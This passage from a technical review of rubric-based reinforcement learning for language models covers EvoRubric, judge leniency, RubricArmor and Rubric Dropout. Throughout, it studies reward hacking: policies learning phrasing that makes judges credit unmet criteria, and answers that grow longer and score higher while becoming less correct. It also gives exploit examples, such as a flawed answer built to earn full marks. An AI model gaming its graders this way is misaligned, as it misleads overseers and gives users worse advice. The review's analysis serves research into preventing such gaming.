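In one of the paper's examples, a user with diabetes asks how to store insulin. The base rubric covers refrigeration, heat, sunlight and a general limit of 28 days at room temperature after opening. After reading the answers, the author adds that some long-acting types last up to 56 days, and that users should roll cloudy insulin instead of shaking it. Both points appear in one of the answers. Reading the answers therefore helps the author find points that only some of them leave out, but helps much less with points that all eight omit, like the recovery key in the laptop example.

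The author's reward, as the revised paper defines it, simplifies to

$$R=v\,\big(1+d+\max(\rho,0)\big)-\text{penalties}$$

where *v* is the share of the rubric's criteria that pass the screen, *d* is the share of those that separate the answers, and *ρ* is the rubric's agreement with the other candidates. The penalties discourage very long rubrics, more than ten criteria, and giving most criteria the same number of points. Since *v* and *d* are shares, one good criterion can earn as much as ten. The formula doesn't reward the author for covering more of what matters.

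*EvoRubrics*, a separate method with a similar name, uses a more circular check. It has the policy revise its answers to fit a rubric, then rewards the rubric's author for the improvement as measured by that same rubric.

### How rubrics agree

EvoRubric measures a rubric's agreement with the other three rubrics by averaging their scores for each answer and correlating those averages with the rubric's own scores.

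Suppose there are only four answers to the insulin question. Answers 1 and 2 wrongly say that every type lasts 28 days after opening, while answers 3 and 4 give the correct limits for different types. Rubrics A, B and C put most of their weight on the 28-day rule, and rubric D puts most of its weight on giving a separate limit for each type.

| Rubric | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Agreement, *ρ* |
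|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.95 |

The other three rubrics give the answers average scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so they favour the opposite pair to rubric D. If every criterion passes the screen and separates the answers, the four rubrics receive rewards of 2.61, 2.95, 2.95 and 2.00. D then has an advantage of −1.62, so the update makes the only correct rubric less likely. The method also leaves D out of the policy's reward and the memory, because both require agreement above 0.2. The policy learns from A, B and C to state the 28-day rule.

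If three of the four rubrics had asked for separate limits, the same calculation would have penalised the one with the error. Agreement among rubrics can therefore remove occasional mistakes, but it reinforces mistakes the model makes most of the time.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training that rewarded a model for giving the same answer repeatedly caused a sudden rise in reward and a collapse in accuracy. The model ended up giving almost the same final answer to every problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that such training makes the model settle on its initial majority answer, and that sampling more varied answers only delays this. The number of training problems may also matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512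 or more. For comparison, EvoRubric trains on 3,000 questions in each field.

EvoRubric has more protection than these methods, because agreement is only part of the rubric author's reward and criteria must also separate the answers. This rules out a rubric that gives every answer the same score, but four rubrics that all favour the answer with the most warnings would still separate the answers and agree almost perfectly.

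Agreement between four rubrics is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2 to 2.5 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, four rubrics would be worth about 2.5 independent rubrics. EvoRubric's four are probably more correlated than that, since one model writes them all after reading the same answers. GPT-OSS-120B also grades with all four, so if it scores long answers too high, it will do so on every rubric and make the rubrics appear to agree.

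Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For EvoRubric, physicians could write rubrics for a few hundred training questions. Developers could then check whether the candidate rubrics that agree most with each other also agree most with the physicians' rubrics.

### What each check contributed

In the revised paper, Guan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the 8B model on HealthBench questions that it hadn't seen in training:

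| Version | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 45.13 |
| Without training the author role | 41.58 |
| Without the reward for agreement | 40.80 |
| Without the reward for separating answers | 38.92 |

Removing the reward for separating answers did the most damage. Without either that reward or the one for agreement, training the rubric-writing model was worse than not training it. With only part of the reward, the model may learn to satisfy the remaining checks at the expense of the others.

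That comparison came out differently in the May version of the paper, where a trained rubric author did better than an untrained model of the same size even without the reward for agreement (51.80 against 48.77). The full method scored 53.97. The evidence for rewarding separation is firmer, because the separation reward was worth 5 to 6 points in both versions, while the agreement reward was worth about 2 points in the May version and more than 4 in the other.

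In the May version, Guan and colleagues also tested the method without the screen. The HealthBench score fell only from 53.97 to 52.42, but the score on a Chinese medical test fell from 70.76 to 65.81, below the untrained model's 68.06. They say invented or false criteria damaged the model's grasp of medical facts. If so, the damage mostly did not show up in the HealthBench score.

### What the screen catches

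Three people also checked the criteria and judged 39.06% invalid when the method ran without the screen, compared with 5.10% with it. That is a large improvement for a screen that uses the same model the author used before training.

The likely reason is that most of the faults don't require knowledge the model lacks. For medical questions, the prompt tells the screen to reject six kinds of criteria:

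- those that conflict with medical facts or guidelines;
- those that a grader couldn't verify or a patient couldn't carry out, such as testing the pH of an ointment at home;
- those that repeat the base rubric in other words;
- generic advice, such as seeing a doctor, unless it is critical to the question;
- those that reward length for its own sake;
- those that require an irrelevant format, such as a table.

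A model can detect most of these faults by reading the criterion carefully, and as a reviewer it may notice some that it overlooked as an author. Conflicts with medical facts are harder for it to catch. If the initial model believed that every type of insulin lasts 28 days, its frozen copy will probably accept a criterion that says so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. A frozen copy has the same developer and base architecture as the author, and both started with the same weights.

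The screen also rejects some valid criteria. Its verdicts matched people's 78.5% of the time, but only about 5% of the criteria that survived the process were invalid, so most of the disagreements were probably over valid criteria that the screen rejected. These rejections can reduce coverage, because a rejected criterion has no effect on the policy's reward.

Freezing the screen keeps it from becoming more lenient, but the model writing the criteria can still learn which criteria pass. The audit gives some reason to watch for this, because the share of stored criteria that were valid, distinct from each other and not already in the base rubric fell from 89% to 75% over four passes through the training data. With the 14B model, the final share was 76%.

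Repetition probably accounts for much of this decline. If about 5% of the stored criteria were still invalid at the end, the remaining 20% must have repeated others. The screen compares new criteria with the base rubric, while the memory rejects only exact copies of stored criteria, so a reworded version of a stored criterion can pass both checks. The policy then earns extra reward for the same quality, as if that criterion had more weight.

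Repetition occurs in other methods too. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues reran *EVOLM*'s alternating schedule, between 16% and 28% of rubrics contained two criteria where meeting one largely meant meeting the other. Comparing new criteria with stored ones by meaning would be a simple improvement to EvoRubric's memory.

### What people thought of the answers

The same three people compared EvoRubric answers to 50 medical questions with answers from two similar training methods, without knowing which model had written each answer. One method used an untrained model of the same size to write the rubrics, and the other used GPT-4.1. Excluding ties, people preferred the EvoRubric answers overall in 60.0% of comparisons with the first method and 55.8% with the second.

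With so few questions, neither result is clear evidence of better answers. The 55.8% must be 24 wins and 19 losses, since no other split of 50 or fewer questions gives that figure. The 60% is at most 30 wins and 20 losses, and a fair coin tossed 50 times would land heads at least 30 times about 10% of the time.

EvoRubric's largest advantages were in conciseness and relevance. Results for factual correctness were close, and most safety comparisons were ties. The other two methods won more often on completeness.

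Several parts of the method could make answers less complete. The screen rejects criteria that reward length, and the rubric author gets no extra reward for covering more topics. Deleting saturated criteria may also contribute. If all eight answers warn against shaking insulin, the method deletes the criterion for that warning, and a later version of the policy can drop the warning without losing reward unless the base rubric asks for it or the rubric author writes a new criterion for it. None of the experiments isolates these effects. Guan and colleagues could test the effect of deletion by keeping saturated criteria in the policy's reward and counting how often its answers stop meeting them.

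### How much of the loop is still the model's own?

Guan and colleagues describe EvoRubric as free of external rubric generators, and it's true that no outside model writes the criteria. But the verdicts come from GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters as the smaller policy. Those verdicts determine the policy's score, which criteria separate the answers, and how well the rubrics agree, so they train the rubric writer as well as the policy.

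| Method | Judge | What shows the author that its criteria are good |
|---|---|---|
| *EVOLM* | Frozen 1.7B model | The order of two of the policy's own answers |
| RACE | Frozen 1.7B model | The order of two answers under the failed rubric |
| DynamicRubric | Frozen verifier | Separation of answers, and existing rankings |
| RLCER | Frozen 4B model, trained on a stronger model's verdicts | Correct final answers |
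| EvoRubric | Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | Separation, agreement, and a screen by the initial model |

A judge can add knowledge through its verdicts. Suppose a criterion requires "the correct storage limit for each type of insulin". Writing this criterion doesn't require knowledge of the limits, but applying it does. A judge such as GPT-OSS-120B may well have that knowledge, in which case the policy learns the correct limits from its verdicts. A strong judge can correct some blind spots that *EVOLM*'s 1.7B judge probably couldn't, but only if the criterion doesn't state the facts itself.

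EvoRubric's results are hard to interpret as self-improvement. The 8B model may have improved because it wrote better criteria, or because a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded thousands of its answers. Comparing trained and untrained rubric writers doesn't settle this, since GPT-OSS-120B also helps train the rubric writer.

Two further runs would help show where the improvement comes from. One would use a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge instead of GPT-OSS-120B, so that no knowledge could come from a larger model. If most of the improvement remained, much of it could be credited to the model's own criteria. The other would have GPT-OSS-120B give each answer a single overall rating without a rubric. If this did as well as the full method, the larger judge's knowledge would be the simpler explanation.

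## Does a rising score mean better answers?

EvoRubric uses a judge much larger than its policy and a fixed base rubric. The score can still rise while the answers stay the same or get worse, because the judge may credit criteria that the answers don't meet, or the criteria may leave out something that matters.

Let *p* be the share of criteria that the answers really meet, and *o* the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly credits. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the score is

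$$S=p+o(1-p)$$

Suppose the share of criteria that the answers meet, *p*, stays at 30% throughout training. If the policy learns phrases that raise *o*, the rate at which the judge passes unmet criteria, from 10% to 40%, the score climbs from 0.37 to 0.58. A more accurate judge would reveal that *p* hadn't changed. But it wouldn't reveal a missing criterion, because *p* can rise while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

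A model that writes its own criteria makes omissions worse, since its rubric and its answers tend to have the same gaps. It makes a separate judge less accurate only if it words the criteria so vaguely that the judge can easily give credit wrongly. A model that grades itself on other people's criteria can introduce errors only through its verdicts, so such cases show how much harm comes from the judging alone.

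### Self-grading on physicians' criteria

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' criteria (about 11 per conversation). At each step, the model writes four answers to a prompt, then checks each answer against each criterion separately. GRPO updates the model on the resulting scores, which changes the judge as well as the policy.

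GPT-4.1 then graded the trained models on HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 questions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge | 0.486 and 0.500 (two settings) |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |

Training with self-grading did slightly better than training with a frozen judge. The large gain in GPT-4.1's scores can't come from the model grading itself more leniently, and the model's agreement with physicians' verdicts didn't decline during training.

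The self-grades were inflated, though. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a model from another company, gave the same answers 0.250. About three-quarters of the excess therefore appears even when another model does the grading, which suggests general leniency more than self-preference. Such leniency does little harm in GRPO if it raises the scores of all answers in a group equally.

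GPT-4.1 graded the answers using the same kind of criteria as the training, so its scores can't rule out that the criteria left something out. The trained model's answers became more complete but longer and less readable. In one example, a French-speaking user with no doctor nearby asks whether a tetanus booster is due after five years or ten, and whether it can wait. On the three criteria the paper lists, the original model's answer scores 0 and the trained model's gets full marks, partly for establishing where the user lives. That answer has 15 numbered sections, several of which repeat the same advice. It asks for the user's country only in its last sentence, to help find a vaccination centre. The physicians wanted the location because booster recommendations differ between countries.

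AI companies also use self-grading in their main models. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. The model uses core rubrics that express the company's general values, rubrics that staff wrote for particular instructions, and prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking. According to a summary by DigitalOcean, one prescriptive rule forbids opening an answer with praise. The model may weigh some of these rubrics against its own preferences, so the written criteria don't fully determine which answer it picks.

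To keep the judging accurate, Moonshot AI continually trains the critic on answers to tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics. This assumes that skill at judging checkable work carries over to judging a short story. K2's benchmark results can't confirm this, because the model also learned from many other rewards. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, also judge their own answers when training on tasks that are hard to verify.

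### A weak judge and a panel of three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the two ways a score can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a dataset of model-written criteria. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers on the same criteria, so any difference from the training judge's score came from how the judges applied the criteria. The panel later compared answers without the rubrics to find faults the criteria missed.

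Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then calculated the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

*N* is 1 if the credit is new, *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and *w* is the criterion's weight.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
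|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, about two in three new credits were wrong. Overall, GPT-4o-mini gave roughly seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its training score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in wrong credits, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent it.

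The figures for GPT-OSS-120B may overstate its errors. In a separate test, it matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something the answer left unstated as if it were stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges.

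In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that judges usually still gave credit for a criterion after the content it required was removed. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements instead, the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%, so the required content did make a difference.

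In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines vary by region, gives no schedule, and still gets credit for the criterion. They point out that a criterion worded "considers the patient's location" would make this mistake easier to make than "asks for the patient's location". A policy that writes its own criteria could therefore get more undeserved credit from a separate judge by wording those criteria loosely.

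### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Paying three leading models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It shows how far the policy has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
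3. Calculate it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the value in step 2 from the value in step 3, and average the results.

For one answer *o* of |*o*| tokens to a prompt *x* with rubric *C*, the gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|o|}\Big[\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)\Big]$$

On average, the gap is zero or negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. A gap of −0.3 means that the policy gives each token about 74% of the probability without the rubric that it gave with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, the figure rises to 90%.

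This works as a target because the policy writes much better answers when given the criteria. On medical questions, the panel scored these answers at least 0.45 higher than the policy's ordinary answers, and their quality stayed stable during training.

The gap tracked the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, near when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score did not indicate this peak. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the narrowest gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the highest training score.

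The measure would be much less useful with self-written criteria. If a policy's rubric lists only things it would do anyway, adding the rubric to the prompt hardly changes its answers, so the gap is close to zero from the start. A policy that had learned to write empty criteria would then look like one that had learned to meet demanding ones. A fixed reference rubric would avoid this, but it still couldn't reveal a fault that it leaves out.

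### When the criteria reward the wrong answer

Even with the strong judge, rubric scores differed greatly from answer quality. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers 78.4% of the time without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

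Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the rubrics explains this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell slightly for the second. Answers also became 2.8 times as long. A longer answer can include more of what the rubric lists, but also more errors that the rubric doesn't penalise.

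However, the comparison without rubrics has its own criteria, which count against the trained policy's style. Under its prompt, judges must score conciseness, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions may be sensible for medical advice, but the size of the reversal probably depends on them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with physicians' criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for individual questions, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, that physicians had agreed on for common situations. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters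 and failed both of the agreed criteria for that case.

The paper attributes part of the damage to adding up the scores for individual criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one requires telling the user to seek emergency care. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 0.9. If the criteria are instead split into two groups of five, and a group counts only when the answer meets all five, the same answer scores 0.5.

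Grouping the original criteria in this way, without rewording them, recovered a third of the loss. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main cause. The paper's full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained with this method scored 36.8 on the agreed criteria, well below the untrained model's 54.1.

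The damage varied by subject. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in creative writing and general dialogue. They disagreed about science.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can look for such gaps before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a rubric and then try to write a bad answer that earns full marks on it. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. In another example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what it must say, so a wrong definition passes.

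Each round of the method, RubricArmor, has two steps:

1. The attacker writes a flawed answer. The attack succeeds if the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality check confirms that the flaw matters.
2. The model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are still there.

The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite filled every other role.

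Rubrics that Gemini wrote directly from the prompt picked the better answer in 70.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, against 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the sample answers weren't written to exploit the rubric, and to 71.7% when the model looked for weaknesses without writing any answers. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and benchmark.

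The same model wrote the flawed rubrics and found many of their flaws, so its first drafts fell short of what it could produce. This is encouraging for self-written criteria, but review by the same model wouldn't catch an omission it can't recognise, like the recovery key in the laptop example.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) changes how training uses a rubric instead of rewriting it. The paper observes that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. If opening with a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised" on every prompt, the policy will learn to open every answer that way. The method therefore leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, but always keeps at least three. All the answers in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

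The experiments used RubricHub's rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers on two other benchmarks as an outside check. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score with Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table shows the outside judge's scores for policies of that size:

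| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but hardly changed the peaks. A developer with a reliable outside judge would do better to stop training at the peak, particularly in science, where even the best dropout run later lost more than 16 points. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

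Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar meanings and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It improved the outside judge's score further at the same dropout rate. Neither version helps when the full rubric leaves something out, since every subset of the criteria leaves it out too.

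### If the policy wrote the criteria

In none of these studies did the policy write the criteria that it trained on:

| Study | Who wrote the criteria | Who judged during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Physicians | The policy |
| *Kimi K2* | The company and its annotators | The policy |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Other models | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B |
| Fan and Yoon, tests of judges | Physicians | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini |
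| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Other models | Doubao-mini |
| *Rubric Armor* | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | A separate judge |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Other models | GPT-4o-mini |

The findings about judges should also apply to self-written criteria, because a judge's tendency to credit missing content doesn't depend on who wrote the rubric. They are a particular concern for *EVOLM* and RACE, whose judge has only 1.7 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria. Ye and colleagues' results show that training can help even with an imperfect judge, but their judge, Qwen3-32B, applied detailed criteria from physicians.

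How much harm omissions would do is less certain. They caused problems in these experiments even though the policy hadn't written the rubrics. If it had, gaps shared by the policy and its rubrics would probably make the problems worse. But most of these experiments kept the rubrics fixed, while *EVOLM*, RACE and EvoRubric add or rewrite criteria as the policy changes. A new criterion can penalise a shortcut the policy has just learned, if the model identifies the shortcut as a fault.

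## Would a stronger or unrelated model write better criteria?

If a model leaves the same gaps in its rubrics as in its answers, rubrics from a different author should give it a better reward signal. A fair test changes the rubric author and keeps the policy and judge the same.

### Changing only the author

Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics for about 4,000 HealthBench conversations without seeing reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of rubrics and tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

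| Author | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |
| o3-mini with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Qwen-7B-Instruct has the same size and family as the policy, so its criteria are close to self-written. GPT-4o's criteria did 2.3 points better than Qwen-7B-Instruct's. GPT-4o-mini, from another company, did no better than the largest Qwen model, so there is no sign that an unrelated author has an advantage. With o3-mini's rubrics, a reference answer improved the result by 3.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the six authors. Human-written rubrics reached 34.8%.

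Lyu and colleagues found that who wrote the criteria made even less difference. In their crafting game, a 4-billion-parameter policy completed 72.3% of tasks when it wrote and applied its own criteria. It completed 71.4% when Kimi, a frontier model, wrote the criteria and the policy applied them, and 73.1% when Kimi did both. These differences are close to the variation between runs. Using one general rubric for every subtask lowered the completion rate to 67.8%, so tailoring the criteria to the subtask mattered more than who wrote them.

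The best source of rubrics can also depend on the test. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one Qwen3-8B policy with rubrics from several sources. GPT-5's rubrics gave the best results on two research benchmarks, but rubrics from the paper's own bootstrapping procedure did better on general knowledge.

### GPT-4.1 against an 8B author

Li and colleagues report a clearer advantage for self-written criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B with criteria from three sources, using the same 1.7B judge each time. One source was trained to tell newer answers from older ones.

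| Author | HumanEval+ | Average of 12 benchmarks | Average without HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73.7 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.2 | 69.3 | 67.7 |

The trained author leads GPT-4.1 by an average of 2.6 points across 12 tests, but almost all of that lead comes from one programming test, HumanEval+. The gap there is 27.5 points, which adds 27.5/12, or 2.3 points, to the average lead. Without that test, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points, and the untrained Qwen3-8B falls slightly behind GPT-4.1.

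GPT-4.1's criteria may not be the reason for its low programming score. Li and colleagues tested two other methods in which GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics and the same small judge applies them. The resulting policies scored 77.4 and 75.2 on HumanEval+. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics in all three runs, most of the difference must come from how the methods prompt it and combine the scores, or from chance.

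GPT-4.1's criteria were more useful than the untrained Qwen3-8B's for judging other models' answers. The small judge scored 36.6% on RewardBench-2 with GPT-4.1's criteria, about midway between its scores with Qwen3-8B's criteria before and after training. But accuracy in judging is a poor guide to how well a reward works in training. Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that scores answers without written criteria, reached 86.4% on RewardBench-2, yet the policy trained with it averaged only 59.7 on the twelve benchmarks.

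Li and colleagues' comparison with expert rubrics also included GPT-4.1 and a second set of questions, ResearchQA. The table shows how often each author's criteria ranked two answers in the experts' order:

| Author | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ResearchQA, without near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 58.4% | 59.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.0% | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 65.3% |

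The trained rubric writer did best throughout. GPT-4.1 did worst when all pairs were counted, but it beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA once the researchers excluded pairs with almost equal scores under the expert rubrics.

This test favours the trained author, which had learned to write for this judge. GPT-4.1 may write criteria that need a more knowledgeable judge. A criterion such as "recommends appropriate follow-up" is enough for a doctor, but a 1.7B model may need the criterion to specify the follow-up. Testing GPT-4.1's criteria with a stronger judge would show how much this matters.

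Some of what the trained author learned may be specific to Qwen judges. Its training greatly improved a Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench-2, but raised OLMo-3-7B's by only 3.4 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 1.4. But Mistral-7B improved by 13.6 points on JudgeBench, so the criteria were of some use outside the Qwen family. In *GenRubric*, trained authors kept their advantage over untrained ones when a GLM model replaced the Qwen judge.

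### The trained author with other policies

The trained rubric-writing model's criteria were also useful for policies other than Qwen3-8B, which suggests that it hadn't learned only what suits that policy. Li and colleagues froze the rubric-writing model and used its criteria to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2, compared with 64.4 under GPT-4.1's criteria, and Llama averaged 46.9, compared with 45.7.

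Each lead again depends on a single benchmark. The Qwen3-4B averages are 64.0 and 63.9 without HumanEval+, and the Llama averages are 44.7 and 44.5 without MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama scored 8.6 points lower on HumanEval+ with the trained author's criteria than with GPT-4.1's, so the programming advantage seen with Qwen3-4B did not appear with Llama. The trained author's criteria work about as well as GPT-4.1's for these policies, which is a good result for a much smaller model.

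In separate runs, Li and colleagues also trained Llama on its own criteria. Together, the runs allow a comparison of four authors for the same policy:

| Author of Llama's criteria | HumanEval+ | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Average of 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 55.8 | 67.7 | 0.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained alongside the policy | 48.9 | 47.7 | 16.3 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 58.8 | 22.6 | 45.7 |
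| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40.5 | 71.4 | 18.4 | 46.9 |

Here, criteria from both outside models worked better than Llama's own. With the untrained Llama's criteria, the policy's open-ended answers collapsed, and its AlpacaEval score fell to almost zero. But the results are erratic. The same criteria gave the best HumanEval+ score, and MMLU varied by almost 24 points between runs. The table is some evidence that an outside model can help, but it doesn't show whether Llama's criteria did worse because of its blind spots or because training was unstable.

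### Authors that read the policy's answers

Guan and colleagues provide a less noisy comparison, since each figure is an average of three runs. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the final answers.

| How the policy got its criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric from the untrained model | 38.89 |
| Fixed rubric from experts | 41.83 |
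| Untrained Qwen3-8B adds criteria during training | 39.53 |
| GPT-4.1 adds criteria during training | 42.25 |
| EvoRubric without training in the author role | 41.58 |
| Full EvoRubric, starting from the experts' rubric | 44.64 |
| Full EvoRubric, starting from the model's rubric | 45.13 |

Every model that added criteria could read the policy's current answers. Replacing the untrained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the criteria writer raised the score by 2.7 points, so a stronger writer helped here. Using the policy itself, trained to write its own criteria, raised the score by another 2.9 points.

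That second gain doesn't show that an 8B model writes better criteria than GPT-4.1, because EvoRubric also screens its criteria and selects them partly by how well candidate rubrics agree. GPT-4.1's criteria were not screened or selected this way. With screening and selection but no training in writing criteria, the policy scored slightly below GPT-4.1. Training it to write criteria then added 3.6 points. The missing comparison is GPT-4.1 with the same screening and selection, which would be affordable because GPT-4.1's criteria cost about $186 per training run.

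When the rubric stayed fixed, experts' rubrics beat model-written ones by 2.9 points. With the full method, which adds criteria during training, the model's own starting rubric did 0.5 points better than the experts', less than the typical variation between runs. The added criteria seem to make up for a weaker starting rubric. But an expert's criterion about a dangerous drug interaction may be valuable even if it applies to so few questions that omitting it barely changes the average.

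### Can one model apply another's criteria?

Criteria from another model help only if the judge interprets them as intended. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B write criteria for other models to apply. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the judges' scores match perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

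For conversation, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on the criteria Llama wrote. It varied more on GPT-4o's, from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For summaries of biomedical papers, agreement did not exceed 0.20 on any criterion from either model.

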